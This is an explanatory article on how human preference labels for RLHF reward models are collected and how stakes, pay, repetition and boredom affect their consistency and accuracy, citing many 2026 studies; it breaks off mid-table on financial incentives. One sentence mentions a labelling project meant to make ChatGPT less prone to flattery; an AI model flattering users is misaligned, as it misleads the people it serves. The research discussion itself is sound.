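# How stakes, pay, repetition and boredom affect human preference labels for reward models

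## How human preference labels are collected and used

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. After this stage it writes fluently but reproduces the patterns in that text, including harmful ones. Developers therefore train it further, and one standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People called labellers read two or more answers to the same prompt and say which is better. Each recorded judgment is a preference label. The developer uses many thousands of these labels to train a second model, the reward model, which can score any answer. The scores then guide the further training of the language model.

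Developers collect human preferences because much of what people want from an answer can't be checked against an answer key. A program can check a sum but not whether a poem is any good. Most readers can say which of two poems they prefer, even if they could write neither. In *Lecture 8* of a 2026 course on training models on human preferences, Lambert says the basic reason to collect preferences is that judging is far easier than generating.

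Much of a reward model's quality therefore depends on how people judge. Most labellers are paid to answer questions that somebody else asked. They live with none of the consequences of their choices, and they make the same sort of choice hundreds of times. Economists and psychologists have long studied whether people choose carefully under such conditions, but AI researchers took up the question fairly recently.

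### From a prompt to a trained model

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides the process into four steps. People first rank answers, and the developer combines the rankings where several people judged the same answers. The developer then trains a reward model on the rankings and adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, an investigation for the news site 404 Media, described how OpenAI's contractors carry out the first step. The contractor picks a task from a dashboard and sees a prompt from a real ChatGPT user, sometimes with the whole conversation and a summary of what the chatbot has stored about that user. The contractor writes down what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques a set of answers. One instruction guide specifies a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm".

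Suppose a user asks for a letter to a landlord about broken heating, and the labeller prefers a short, firm answer to a friendlier one twice as long. The reward model usually receives only the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer, though the labeller may have used a finer scale. Early work on Claude used an eight-point scale with no option to call a tie, and the public voting site Arena has used a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. But according to Lambert, almost everyone reduces the choice to chosen and rejected before training, so "much better" and "slightly better" produce the same record.

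*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives typical quantities for a large project:

- 50,000 to 100,000 prompts, with four to eight answers to each
- three labellers per pair, at $2–5 per comparison
- 100,000 to 500,000 pairs in the final dataset

The guide also recommends discarding any pair on which fewer than 70% of the labellers agree. With three labellers, a two-to-one split is 67% agreement, so only unanimous pairs are kept. At the quoted prices, the kept pairs alone would cost between $200,000 and $2.5 million.

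For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a smaller project, researchers from Cambridge, Stanford and three other universities dropped most of the labels they collected. They recruited people through Prolific, a website where researchers hire participants for short online tasks. Each participant compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history, in which one answer drew on stored personal details and the other did not. The researchers collected 972 first-time judgements. They discarded 151 for failed attention checks, missing answers or other odd behaviour, and another 148 because they were ties. They also excluded the "slightly better" choices, because participants reversed too many of them when they saw the same pairs three days later. That left 291 pairs for the reward model, 30% of the first-time judgements.

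Developers use a trained reward model's scores in two ways. In reinforcement learning, the language model repeatedly writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring kinds of answer more probable. Developers can also have the language model generate several answers, such as sixteen, and keep the one with the top score, either to show to a user or to serve as a new training example. Some methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and train the language model on the labels themselves, but they depend on the labels just as much.

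### The Bradley–Terry model

To learn scores from choices, the developer needs a rule that connects the two. Nearly everyone uses one that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answers A and B have scores s_A and s_B, then

P(labeller prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

If the short letter to the landlord scores 3.2 and the long one scores 1.0, the gap is 2.2. The model then predicts that 1/(1 + e^−2.2), or about 90%, of labellers will pick the short letter. Scores of 103.2 and 101 would give the same prediction, because only the gap matters. A gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of zero gives an even split.

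Training uses the formula in reverse, searching for the scores that make the labellers' choices most probable. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the labeller's actual choice. With a gap of 2.2, the penalty is 0.105 for a label favouring the short letter and 2.3 for one favouring the long letter. Each label pushes on the gap with a strength equal to one minus that same probability. This is 0.10 for the expected choice and 0.90 for the surprising one, so a surprising label pushes nine times as hard. A developer wants this if the labeller noticed something the reward model's scores didn't reflect, but not if the labeller clicked the wrong button. The triple of prompt, chosen and rejected doesn't show which happened.

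The formula assumes that each answer has one score for all labellers, so it treats real differences in taste between them as noise. It also assumes that how often A beats C follows from how often A beats B and B beats C. If both of those rates are nine in ten, A must beat C about 99 times in 100.

The most important assumption of the Bradley–Terry model here is that the chance of picking the lower-scoring answer depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores. The model predicts many mistakes when the gap is small and very few when it is large; at a gap of 6, the worse answer should win about once in 400 comparisons. But a labeller who has stopped reading picks the worse answer half the time, however large the gap. The formula has no term for inattention, the time of day, the fee, or the number of comparisons the labeller has already done.

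Economists have identified conditions under which a single number can represent someone's preferences. Lambert argues that essentially none of these hold in RLHF, because preferences change during and after labelling, depend on framing, and can be circular when answers are complicated, so that a labeller prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The usual practical defence is that if mistakes are random and not too frequent, the better answer still wins most of its comparisons and the scores come out in roughly the right order. How well this defence works depends on the kind of mistakes labellers make.

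### Who labels, and on what terms

Academic projects get many of their labels from crowd platforms such as Prolific, which offer short tasks to anyone who qualifies. The participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* spent about half an hour each, and most took part only once.

The large AI companies mostly rely on contractors managed by other firms. CWA, an American union that organises some of these workers, describes long chains of suppliers and online platforms between the technology company and the worker. Google, for example, has bought rating services from Accenture and earlier from Appen, according to a Guardian report quoted in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025). Casilli, a sociologist who studies this labour, writes in *New Report by AFP* that his own research found that labellers are generally between 18 and 30 and that most live in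 low-wage countries.

Preference labelling is shifting towards specialists. As models improve, generalists have more trouble telling a good answer from a merely plausible one. beSpacific's *Inside the OpenAI project where freelancers train ChatGPT* reproduces a Business Insider article on a project that has employed 3,000 to 4,000 freelancers with knowledge of particular occupations, from farming to commercial flying. Business Insider's *Inside the unseen operation to turbocharge Claude Code* described software engineers who compare code from two unnamed models and choose the version they prefer, following guidelines from Snorkel, the data company that hired them. dev.ua, a Ukrainian news site, reported that there were nearly 1,000 of these engineers. Academic teams also hire specialists, on a small scale. For *StoryAlign* (2026), a project on judging fiction, the researchers hired English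 students on formal contracts and reviewed a random sample of their work after every 50 groups of stories.

Users also label answers without pay. ChatGPT sometimes shows them two answers side by side to choose between, and many products have a thumbs-up button. Visitors to Arena type their own prompt, read answers from two models and vote. According to Lambert, Arena has turned these votes into a business with revenue of about $100 million a year. Users know what they wanted from the answer, but nobody trains them or checks their work, and they vote only when they feel like it.

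For those who do earn money, pay takes three usual forms:

- **Hourly:** a fixed rate for time worked, such as the $14 an hour in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*.
- **Per item:** a fixed fee for each finished task, such as the $280 that dev.ua reports for a coding task of about an hour.
- **Bonus:** an extra sum for volume or for quality; a bonus for measured quality is a kind of performance-based pay.

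### What human labels still do in late 2026

Three cheaper sources of feedback have partly replaced human labels. One is software, which can supply the reward directly when a task has a checkable result, such as a mathematical answer or a program that must pass its tests. Lambert describes preferences as what developers use when there is no right answer. In some domains, software can also create preference pairs by ranking a correct solution above an incorrect one.

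The second substitute is the AI judge, a language model that compares the answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts its cost per comparison at a tenth of a human labeller's and recommends it for scale, but lists human labellers as the option with the best quality.

The third is the rubric, a written list of criteria that an AI judge applies one at a time. Rubrics are often based on human labels. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a language model read batches of labelled pairs and proposed criteria that might explain the participants' choices. A statistical fit to the same choices then set the weight of each criterion, so a careless label would distort both the criteria and their weights. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026), human judges instead score each answer against fixed requirements on facts, safety and format, and then rank the answers side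 by side.

The leading companies still pay people to choose between model responses. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" first among the jobs that workers on outside platforms do for it. A month later, Anthropic (2026) said the training data for Claude Sonnet 5.5 may include user feedback. OpenAI's Project Lily was also running in September, partly to make ChatGPT less prone to flattery. Developers of video models such as *Avatar V* (2026) also train reward models on human comparisons of how natural a generated face looks.

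Developers also test the automatic methods against human judgments. *OSReward* (2026) tests reward models for agents that operate a computer. Six graduate students judged recordings of agents at work, with three students assigned to each recording, and three experienced researchers settled the disagreements. An AI judge's score on this test therefore measures how well it agrees with those nine people.

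Outsiders can't easily tell how much any one commercial model relies on human labels. Lambert calls the collection of this data the most opaque part of the modern training pipeline. Human labels probably make up a smaller share of all feedback than they did a few years ago, and they are probably concentrated where other sources are weakest: taste and tone, expert work that software cannot check, and the testing of AI judges. Errors in these areas are also the hardest to catch by other means.

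### Stakes, hypothetical framing, repetition and boredom

Four features of this work could plausibly affect the labels.

Stakes are what a person gains or loses depending on their choice. For the labeller comparing the two letters to the landlord, they are close to zero, since the fee is the same for A and B. A labeller who reads both letters and honestly picks the worse one will usually hear nothing about it. The main risk for labellers is being caught not doing the work. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that several contractors had lost their jobs for handing their tasks to a chatbot.

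The choice is also hypothetical. The labeller will never send the letter to a landlord, and has to guess what the person who asked for it would want. It is often unclear whose preference the labeller should report. Coyne distinguishes three possibilities: labellers may be applying the developer's views to new cases, giving evidence about some fact (including what the public thinks), or deciding the matter themselves as representatives of the public. The same person may judge a pair of responses differently when asked "Which best fits company policy?" than when asked "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" Using the labeller's own questions only partly solves these problems. The Prolific participants judged answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT, but they had already received an answer by then.

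Labelling is repetitive because of how developers build the datasets. Four answers to one prompt make six pairs, and eight make 28, so a labeller can see the same prompt and the same answer many times in a row. Some projects also deliberately repeat a pair to check whether the labeller makes the same choice.

The volume of work causes boredom. Nine specialists, who had to write out their reasons, spent roughly 800 hours on *OSReward*, or about 90 hours each if they shared the work equally. Commercial contractors may continue for months. Some can set their own pace. A journalist interviewed by Nieman Lab, for example, rates other people's chats on the platform Outlier whenever she has time, mostly in half-hour blocks. Others are already tired when they start. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists people who label outside their full-time jobs among the main groups doing the better-paid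 work.

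## Consistency and accuracy are different things

To find out whether low stakes or boredom make preference labels worse, researchers need a way to measure label quality. They use four measures, and a labeller can do well on one and badly on another.

- Repeat agreement is the share of comparisons on which the same person gives the same answer a second time.
- Inter-labeller agreement is the share of comparisons on which two different people give the same answer.
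- Transitivity holds when a person who prefers A to B, and B to C, also prefers A to C.
- Accuracy is the agreement of a label with an independent standard, such as a verified answer or the labeller's own considered view.

A labeller who always picks the longer answer has 100% repeat agreement. Their choices are also transitive, because length puts any set of answers in order, and they have 100% inter-labeller agreement with a colleague who follows the same rule. Their accuracy, however, is the share of the time that the longer answer is better. Real labellers have a milder form of this habit. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026), people recruited through Prolific rated AI answers from 1 to 100. They gave higher ratings to longer answers, and also to whichever answer came second.

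Labellers can also do well on one measure of consistency and badly on another. Suppose a labeller prefers A to B for its tone, B to C for its detail and C to A for its accuracy, and would make the same choices on any day. Repeat agreement is perfect, but the choices are circular, so no set of scores can reproduce them. Two people with firm and opposite tastes will each repeat their own choices but never agree with each other. Random choices can also pass a transitivity test easily. Choices on three pairs can come out in eight ways, and only two of those are circular, so someone flipping a coin for each pair passes three times in four.

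If each answer is an independent draw, people on average cannot agree with each other more often than they agree with themselves, because wavering lowers both kinds of agreement, while differences in taste lower only agreement between labellers. Under the same assumption, high accuracy implies fairly high repeat agreement. For example, someone who is right 90% of the time on two-way questions repeats at least 82% of their answers. However, high repeat agreement does not imply high accuracy.

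### Accurate by whose standard

Without an answer key, the standard for accuracy depends on which of Coyne's three roles the labellers have. When they apply the developer's policy, their labels are accurate if they match the developer's own answers, and the developer can overrule any label. When they judge a question of fact, their labels are accurate if they match the facts. When they provide evidence of public opinion, no single label is right or wrong, but if 60% of the public prefers answer A, the labels are accurate as a group when 60 out of 100 favour A. Labellers who decide as representatives of the public have no outside standard, though they can still misread an answer or click the wrong button.

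Coyne considers inter-labeller agreement a sensible check for policy and facts, but not for public opinion and representative decisions, where the developer may need to record the disagreement. The 70% agreement filter in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* therefore suits a project on policy, but in a project on taste it removes the contested pairs and makes people in the dataset seem to agree far more than they do.

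### Agreement between people

Raw agreement percentages mislead when one verdict is much more common than the other. For *PairPref* (2026), a test of when an AI model should apply a preference it has stored about someone, two people checked 200 pairs of situations and agreed on 99.5%. But their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.000. With only one disagreement in 200, a kappa of 0 is possible only if one of them gave the same verdict every time, so the 99.5% is not evidence that both could recognise a case that called for the other verdict. Preference projects that shuffle the order of the answers mostly avoid this problem, because chance agreement is then about 50%.

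Against that baseline, people agree only moderately on which AI answer is better. Broukhim and colleagues list earlier agreement figures of 63% for Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless answers and 73–77% for summaries of texts. In their own experiment, the reliability of one person's rating of a written answer was 0.24, on a scale where 1 would mean that ratings differ only because the answers do. Averaging the ratings of about nine people raised it to 0.74. The standard formula gives a reliability of about 0.49 for three people, which the *Hitchhiker's Guide* gives as the typical number of labellers per pair.

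Preferences pooled from enough people can be very stable. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected preferences between chatbot answers that contained advertisements, repeatedly split the data into random halves, and estimated the preferences from each half. The two sets of estimates matched almost perfectly, with a reliability of about 0.97. But pooling only removes errors that differ from person to person. A bias that everyone shares, such as favouring longer answers, appears in both halves and doesn't lower the reliability.

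People can also disagree with each other even when each person rates consistently. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the similarity of two AI answers on a five-point scale and later rated some of the pairs again in reverse order. No second rating differed from the first by more than one point. But agreement between people, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure, was only 0.33 for similarity of meaning and 0.61 for similarity of form. They seem to have had different but fairly fixed ideas of what makes two answers alike.

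### Why ambivalence and carelessness look the same

When people do change their answers, the natural suspicion is that they weren't paying attention. A simple model shows why repeat agreement can't settle this. Suppose a labeller judges a share a of the items with care and flips a coin on the rest; a is the attention rate. When judging with care, the labeller picks the first answer with probability p. Overall, the chance that a label favours the first answer is

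q = ap + (1 − a)/2

If the same pair comes up again and the labeller has forgotten it, the two labels match when both favour the first answer or both favour the second:

repeat agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

Now take a repeat agreement of 68%. It implies that q is 0.8, since 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. (A q of 0.2 fits too, but that only swaps the names of the answers.) Very different labellers have a q of 0.8:

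| Attention rate | Choice when attentive | Share of labels for the favoured answer | Repeat agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80/20 | 80% | 68% |
| 75% | 90/10 | 80% | 68% |
| 60% | 100/0 | 80% | 68% |

The labeller in the top row reads everything and is in two minds. The one in the bottom row has no doubt at all about which answer is better, but reads only three pairs in five. Putting the first equation into the second gives

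repeat agreement = ½ + 2a²(p − ½)²

The probability of each label depends on the labeller's attention, a, and preference, p, only through the product a(p − ½). Halving attention has the same effect as moving the preference halfway towards an even split, so showing the same pair a hundred more times would not distinguish the two.

In the top row, the Bradley–Terry model converts an 80/20 choice into a score gap of 1.39, which correctly describes a mild preference. In the bottom row, one label in five is a mistake, so a reward model that learns the same gap badly understates how much better the winning answer is. A developer would want to treat these labellers differently, because higher pay or shorter sessions might help the second but would do nothing for the first, who is already doing the job properly.

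Items on which any careful reader would make the same choice can distinguish an ambivalent labeller from a careless one. The ambivalent labeller always gets them right, while the careless one gets them wrong 20% of the time. This only works if people are as careless on easy pairs as on hard ones, which is doubtful, because a reader can spot a nonsensical answer at a glance and still not compare two decent ones properly.

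The model also assumes that the labeller has forgotten the pair. Someone who remembers the first choice can repeat it, which raises repeat agreement without making the label any better. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) reviewed how natural language processing researchers measure repeat agreement. They found only 56 papers that reported it, out of more than 80,000 in the field's main archive. Fifteen of the 56 didn't give enough information to work out the time between the two rounds, and most of the others had shown the item again in the same session.

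### What happens when people answer twice

The most direct measurement of how consistently people choose between AI answers is small. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten of the Prolific participants judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). They did so in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%) when they had first called an answer "much better", and in 17 of 29 (58.6%) when they had called it "slightly better".

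Under the attention model, these two rates correspond to an 85/15 choice and a 71/29 choice. The conversion is rough because participants could also answer "about the same", so some of the 24 mismatches may be changes to a tie rather than reversals. The sample is also too small to support a strong conclusion. The 68% figure has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, and if "much" and "slightly" choices were equally consistent, a gap as large as the one observed between them would appear by chance about one time in six.

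If the gap is real, it is what the Bradley–Terry model predicts for close calls. Low repeat agreement on the "slightly better" pairs is therefore weak evidence that the labels are bad, and the researchers removed the close calls from their data when they dropped those pairs.

Abercrombie and colleagues ran a larger retest on simpler tasks. They took 50 texts from each of four existing datasets, choosing texts on which earlier labellers had disagreed, and asked crowd workers to classify them, for example as offensive or not offensive. Two weeks later the workers labelled the same texts again, and 16 of the original 30 finished both rounds. These workers repeated 74.2% of their own labels, while pairs of workers agreed on 66.7%. Consistency was similar across workers, ranging from 67.5% to 81.5%.

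The two averages are close, so most of the disagreement between these workers came from individual workers changing their own labels. They would have disagreed much less if each had always given the label they personally favoured. This may be particular to texts picked for being contentious. Abercrombie and colleagues had hoped to use the two measures together to identify the cause of disagreement. Disagreement between consistent workers would suggest differences of opinion, while disagreement between inconsistent workers would suggest ambiguous texts or poor work. The experiment didn't support this, because when two postdoctoral researchers sorted the texts into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward, their categories had no clear relation to the measured agreement. The two researchers also agreed poorly with each other, with kappas from 0.02 to 0.47.

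Experts can be inconsistent too. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into episodes and labelled the function of each, doing this three times at intervals of five weeks to ten months. The expert put the divisions in similar places each time (kappas of 0.47 to 0.73) but often changed the labels (0.17 to 0.29). Unclear instructions are unlikely to explain these changes, because the expert had written the labelling scheme. However, one person's reading of Sumerian myths is weak evidence about how people judge chatbot answers.

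### Kidneys: a test with easy and hard pairs

Two studies of moral choices come closer to separating ambivalence from carelessness, because they repeated easy pairs as well as hard ones. Participants read short descriptions of two fictional patients and chose which should get the only available kidney. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports one experiment with 30 people and another with 82. Each person had up to ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 choices per session. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their details shuffled.

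In the second experiment, participants made their own usual choice 99.0–99.6% of the time on three pairs where nearly everyone agreed, and 86–88% of the time on three controversial pairs. If attention was equal on both kinds of pair, carelessness explains very little of that difference. A 99% rate on an obvious choice implies that participants paid attention at least 98% of the time. Guessing at random on the other 2% of items would make them depart from their usual choice about 1% of the time, but on the controversial pairs they did so about 13% of the time. They also spent longer on those pairs, averaging about nine seconds instead of seven or eight. However, the sample favoured careful people, because the researchers discarded every session in which someone failed an attention check.

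One of the controversial pairs divided the participants 53 to 47, so two people picked at random would agree on it about half the time. Yet each person chose the same patient 86% of the time, which implies that two answers from the same person would match roughly 76% of the time or more. A developer looking only at inter-labeller agreement would mistake these labels for noise, even though most participants had fairly settled views and disagreed with each other.

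Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a bigger version with eight facts about each patient. Of 1,410 participants, 404 completed at least three of the five sessions and passed every attention check. On average they departed from their usual choice 6–20% of the time, depending on the pair, and most often on pairs where some facts favored one patient and some the other. Repeat agreement, the chance that two answers to the same pair match, has to be calculated from these rates. If everyone had the same departure rate, 6% would mean repeat agreement of about 89%, and 20% would mean 68%.

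Ambivalence again seems to explain much of the inconsistency. People were less consistent when a pair was hard to decide by their own apparent priorities, when they weighed more facts, and when they took longer to answer. Carelessness may explain some of it too. The least consistent group also changed how much weight they gave each fact from one session to the next, and they answered faster than people who changed their answers but kept their weights. Models that Keswani and colleagues trained on each person's choices made errors about 16 percentage points more often for this group than for the most consistent one.

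The more consistent participants relied on fewer facts as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues suggest that the cause was either mental fatigue or a view that had become clearer with practice. Either way, someone who starts by weighing eight facts and ends by looking only at expected years of life will probably become more consistent. Rising repeat agreement over a long project could therefore be a sign that labellers are taking shortcuts.

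Some projects nevertheless treat repeat agreement as a measure of quality. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) is a dataset of opinions on what robots should do in social situations. Every participant answered the same 20 scenarios twice, and the combined result gave more weight to those who repeated more of their selections. This reduces the influence of careless people, but also of people who can see both sides. Somebody who approved every proposed action both times would get the highest possible weight. Paying people according to their repeat agreement would have the same weakness.

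### Labels that express no preference

A labeller can also read both answers carefully and have no preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this happens often in RLHF, drawing on sixty years of research into surveys and decisions. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times, and found that on several issues the first answer hardly predicted the second. Many people apparently had no opinion and answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

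Later work found that people often construct a preference on the spot from whatever comes to mind. They may choose A over B and then rate B higher, or decide differently about the same treatment when it is described as having a 10% mortality rate instead of a 90% survival rate. The preference is real at the time, but different wording might have changed it. Both phenomena seem likely when a labeller compares two chatbot answers to a stranger's question about immigration. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that labellers probably do have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

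A non-attitude corresponds to p = ½ in the attention model. The attention rate then has no effect on repeat agreement, which is 50% both for someone who reads every word and has no preference and for someone who reads nothing.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable ratings in two public datasets. In PRISM, people rated answers from their own conversations with AI models on a slider from 1 to 100 that didn't display the number. Among pairs of near-identical items rated by the same person, 136 of 683 (20%) had scores at least 15 points apart. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, and the same method gave 240 of 673 (36%). That figure is hard to interpret because in four of the prompt pairs, one prompt really was more harmful. The other three pairs, which the researchers judged equivalent, are a better test, and 29% of people's paired ratings on them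 differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One participant gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of it.

The researchers then sorted 44 cases from PRISM by likely cause. In each, someone had rated the same answer more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as confusion about the task and one as a real but unsettled view. One person rated the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rated a neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

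These proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are, because every case already had a large gap. The researchers also sorted the cases by their own judgement of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such an answer, so greetings were almost certain to be classed as non-attitudes. A rater who dragged the slider without looking could have produced the same three scores for "Hello".

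In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the participants rated content an average of 13.2 points more harmful than the other half did. Removing the most inconsistent participants changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. If inconsistency were just random error spread evenly across participants, filtering it out should not shift the ratings in one direction.

That makes the choice to filter important, but it doesn't show that the filtered verdicts are more accurate. Someone who rates nearly everything at 100 will almost always count as consistent by this measure, so consistency and high harm ratings may go together partly because of how consistency is measured. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

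### Is an unstable preference still useful?

Preferences don't have to be fixed to be worth recording. Somebody who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on it can be defensible. The Bradley–Terry model turns a 75/25 choice into a score gap of 1.1. A single label favours B one time in four, but a majority of three independent labels favours A 84% of the time, and a majority of nine does so 95% of the time. People waver in a similar way over repeated gambles in the laboratory, and a model of choice that allows for wavering can still learn from them.

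This reply is right about ambivalence, but it fails for non-attitudes, because collecting more random answers adds no information about values. It also fails when something irrelevant influences the labeller's choices. Suppose a labeller has no view on a pair and picks the second answer 75% of the time. If the developer always puts the same answer second, the labels will show a steady 75/25 preference for it. Shuffling the order removes this apparent preference and leaves random labels. A length bias is harder to deal with, because shuffling doesn't change which answer is longer.

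Critics could instead blame most of the instability on inattention. Ghafouri and colleagues respond that the instability persists among people who pass attention checks, and that it varies with wording and content. Neither point is decisive. Attention checks are usually obvious, and inattention may also vary with content, since a bored labeller may well skim greetings but read political arguments. The kidney experiments are stronger evidence against inattention, because the same people were almost perfectly consistent on easy pairs and took longer over the pairs on which they wavered.

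### The swapped-choice experiment

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested labellers with a trick from psychology. In the original experiment, Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between photographs of faces, then secretly swapped the chosen face for the rejected one. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many gave reasons for a choice they had never made. Psychologists call this effect choice blindness.

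Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific and gave each of them 20 pairs of AI answers from Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset. After half of their choices, participants saw one answer alone, labelled as the one they had selected, and were asked to explain why. Four times per person, it was the answer they had rejected. Participants did not object to 182 of the 200 swaps (91%), and 39 of the 50 never objected. One participant had chosen a sensible explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, the participant praised it for being "specific and accurate".

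Participants who didn't object to a swap may still have noticed it, so their silence doesn't show that they had no real preferences. Paid workers who must fill in a box to continue have little reason to stop and report a fault in the website. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the written reasons explicitly mentioned that it was the wrong answer; criticism of the answer's quality didn't count. In all, 40% of the participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine of them described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards despite never having objected to it.

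The written reasons also partly reflect the original choices. In 69 of the 200 cases the reason fitted the answer the participant had picked, in 42 it fitted the substitute, and in 71 it was too vague to tell ("Good response. I like it"). So among people who didn't object, 62% of the reasons that fitted either answer fitted the original. AI models did the initial sorting and Wu checked it.

Even a participant who truly missed the swap may have had a good reason for the first choice. Two answers to the same question often look alike, and the participant had to recognise the chosen one from memory. Failing to do so suggests a poor memory for the text and perhaps a weak preference. Asking for the choice again a few days later would be a more direct test, which Wu lists as future work.

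The 91% is also not an error rate for preference labels, because the experiment swapped the answers after participants had chosen, and ordinary projects don't do that. Agreement with the dataset's existing labels is a more direct check on the choices, and it was only 56%. That is not much better than chance, though the existing labels came from other people who may have had different tastes.

Judging by the swaps, asking labellers to explain or confirm a choice seems an unreliable way to catch a wrong click. Boerstler and colleagues added a confirmation window to their second kidney experiment. It named the patient who was about to receive the kidney and offered a button to go back. On the repeated pairs, participants changed their answer at this step less than 2% of the time. They may have made very few wrong clicks, or they may have confirmed whatever was on the screen.

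## Monetary stakes: does more money at risk improve judgement?

If labellers choose carelessly because nothing depends on their choice, the obvious remedy is to make something depend on it. A developer could pay a bonus for each good label or dock pay for each bad one. The case for doing so has three steps:

1. People try harder when more money depends on the outcome.
2. People who try harder make fewer mistakes.
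3. The mistakes that disappear are the ones that damage the reward model.

Any of these steps can fail on its own. People may ignore a small bonus, work hard for a large one but do no better, or correct their harmless mistakes but not the harmful ones.

A higher hourly wage doesn't raise the stakes of any single comparison. A labeller whose wage goes from $14 to $28 an hour still earns the same whether they choose A or B. The higher wage may, however, attract better labellers and make losing the job worse.

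### What effort buys

Smith and Walker (1993), in *Monetary Rewards and Decision Cost in Experimental Economics*, explain the effect of money with a model in which people weigh the reward for a good decision against the cost of making it. Thinking takes time and is often unpleasant. In a simple version of the model, a person chooses the amount of effort, e, that maximises

stake × accuracy(e) − cost(e)

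A person keeps thinking as long as the increase in expected reward from another minute outweighs the time and effort it takes. More money therefore improves accuracy only where extra effort still raises it.

Some invented numbers show how much depends on this condition. Suppose a labeller earns a bonus of w dollars for each correct choice and values their time at 20 cents a minute. Without any effort they are right half the time. Effort moves them towards a ceiling, M, which depends on what they know, and each minute closes about 40% of the remaining gap:

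accuracy after t minutes = M − (M − ½)e^(−t/2)

The labeller stops when one more minute would bring in only 20 cents of expected bonus. At that point the remaining gap is 0.40/w, so accuracy is M − 0.40/w, provided the bonus is big enough to make any thought worthwhile. On an easy pair, where M is 95%, and a hard one, where M is 60%, the labeller does this:

| Bonus | Easy pair: time | Easy pair: accuracy | Hard pair: time | Hard pair: accuracy |
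|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.2 min | 55% | none | 50% |
| $10 | 4.8 min | 91% | 1.8 min | 56% |
| $100 | 9.4 min | 95% | 6.4 min | 60% |

On the hard pair, raising the bonus from $10 to $100 more than triples the time the labeller spends but adds less than four points of accuracy. No bonus raises accuracy above 60%, because the labeller lacks the knowledge to do better.

The model needs two qualifications. Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments*, point out that some people like mental effort and are especially likely to volunteer for experiments. Someone who enjoys the task may already perform close to their best without a bonus. People also decide how much effort to make based on what they believe it will achieve, so a labeller who is sure of a first impression sees no point in checking it, whatever the bonus.

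### A month's income for a right answer

*Cognitive Biases* (Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, 2023) tested the first two steps with 1,236 students in Nairobi. Each student first answered two questions with no bonus on offer, then two of a different kind, knowing that a correct answer to one of them, picked at random, would earn a bonus. Each session was randomly assigned a bonus of either $1.30 or $130. The median student had an income of about $120 a month.

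The questions came from four famous tests of faulty reasoning:

- **Cognitive Reflection Test:** questions with a tempting wrong answer. A bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 shillings, but most people's first thought is 10.
- **Base-rate neglect:** 1% of women screened have breast cancer, and the test detects 80% of cancers but also gives a false alarm to 9.6% of healthy women. A woman who tests positive has a chance of about 8% of having cancer. Most people guess far higher.
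- **Wason selection task:** the student decides which of four cards to turn over to check a rule, such as "every card with an even number is green on the other side".
- **Anchoring:** the student estimates a quantity after comparing it with an irrelevant number.

The second and third tests each had an abstract version and a more intuitive one. The intuitive base-rate question used counts of women instead of percentages, and the intuitive card question was about checking drinkers' ages in a bar.

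The small bonus had no detectable effect on how long the students spent. The large one did: they took 39% longer than students with the small bonus, or about 72 seconds more per question. Accuracy hardly followed:

| Task | Extra time with the large bonus | Correct with the small bonus | Change with the large bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 35% | 38% | +9.9 points |
| Base rates, abstract | 47% | 11% | −2.7 points |
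| Base rates, intuitive | 52% | 25% | +7.5 points |
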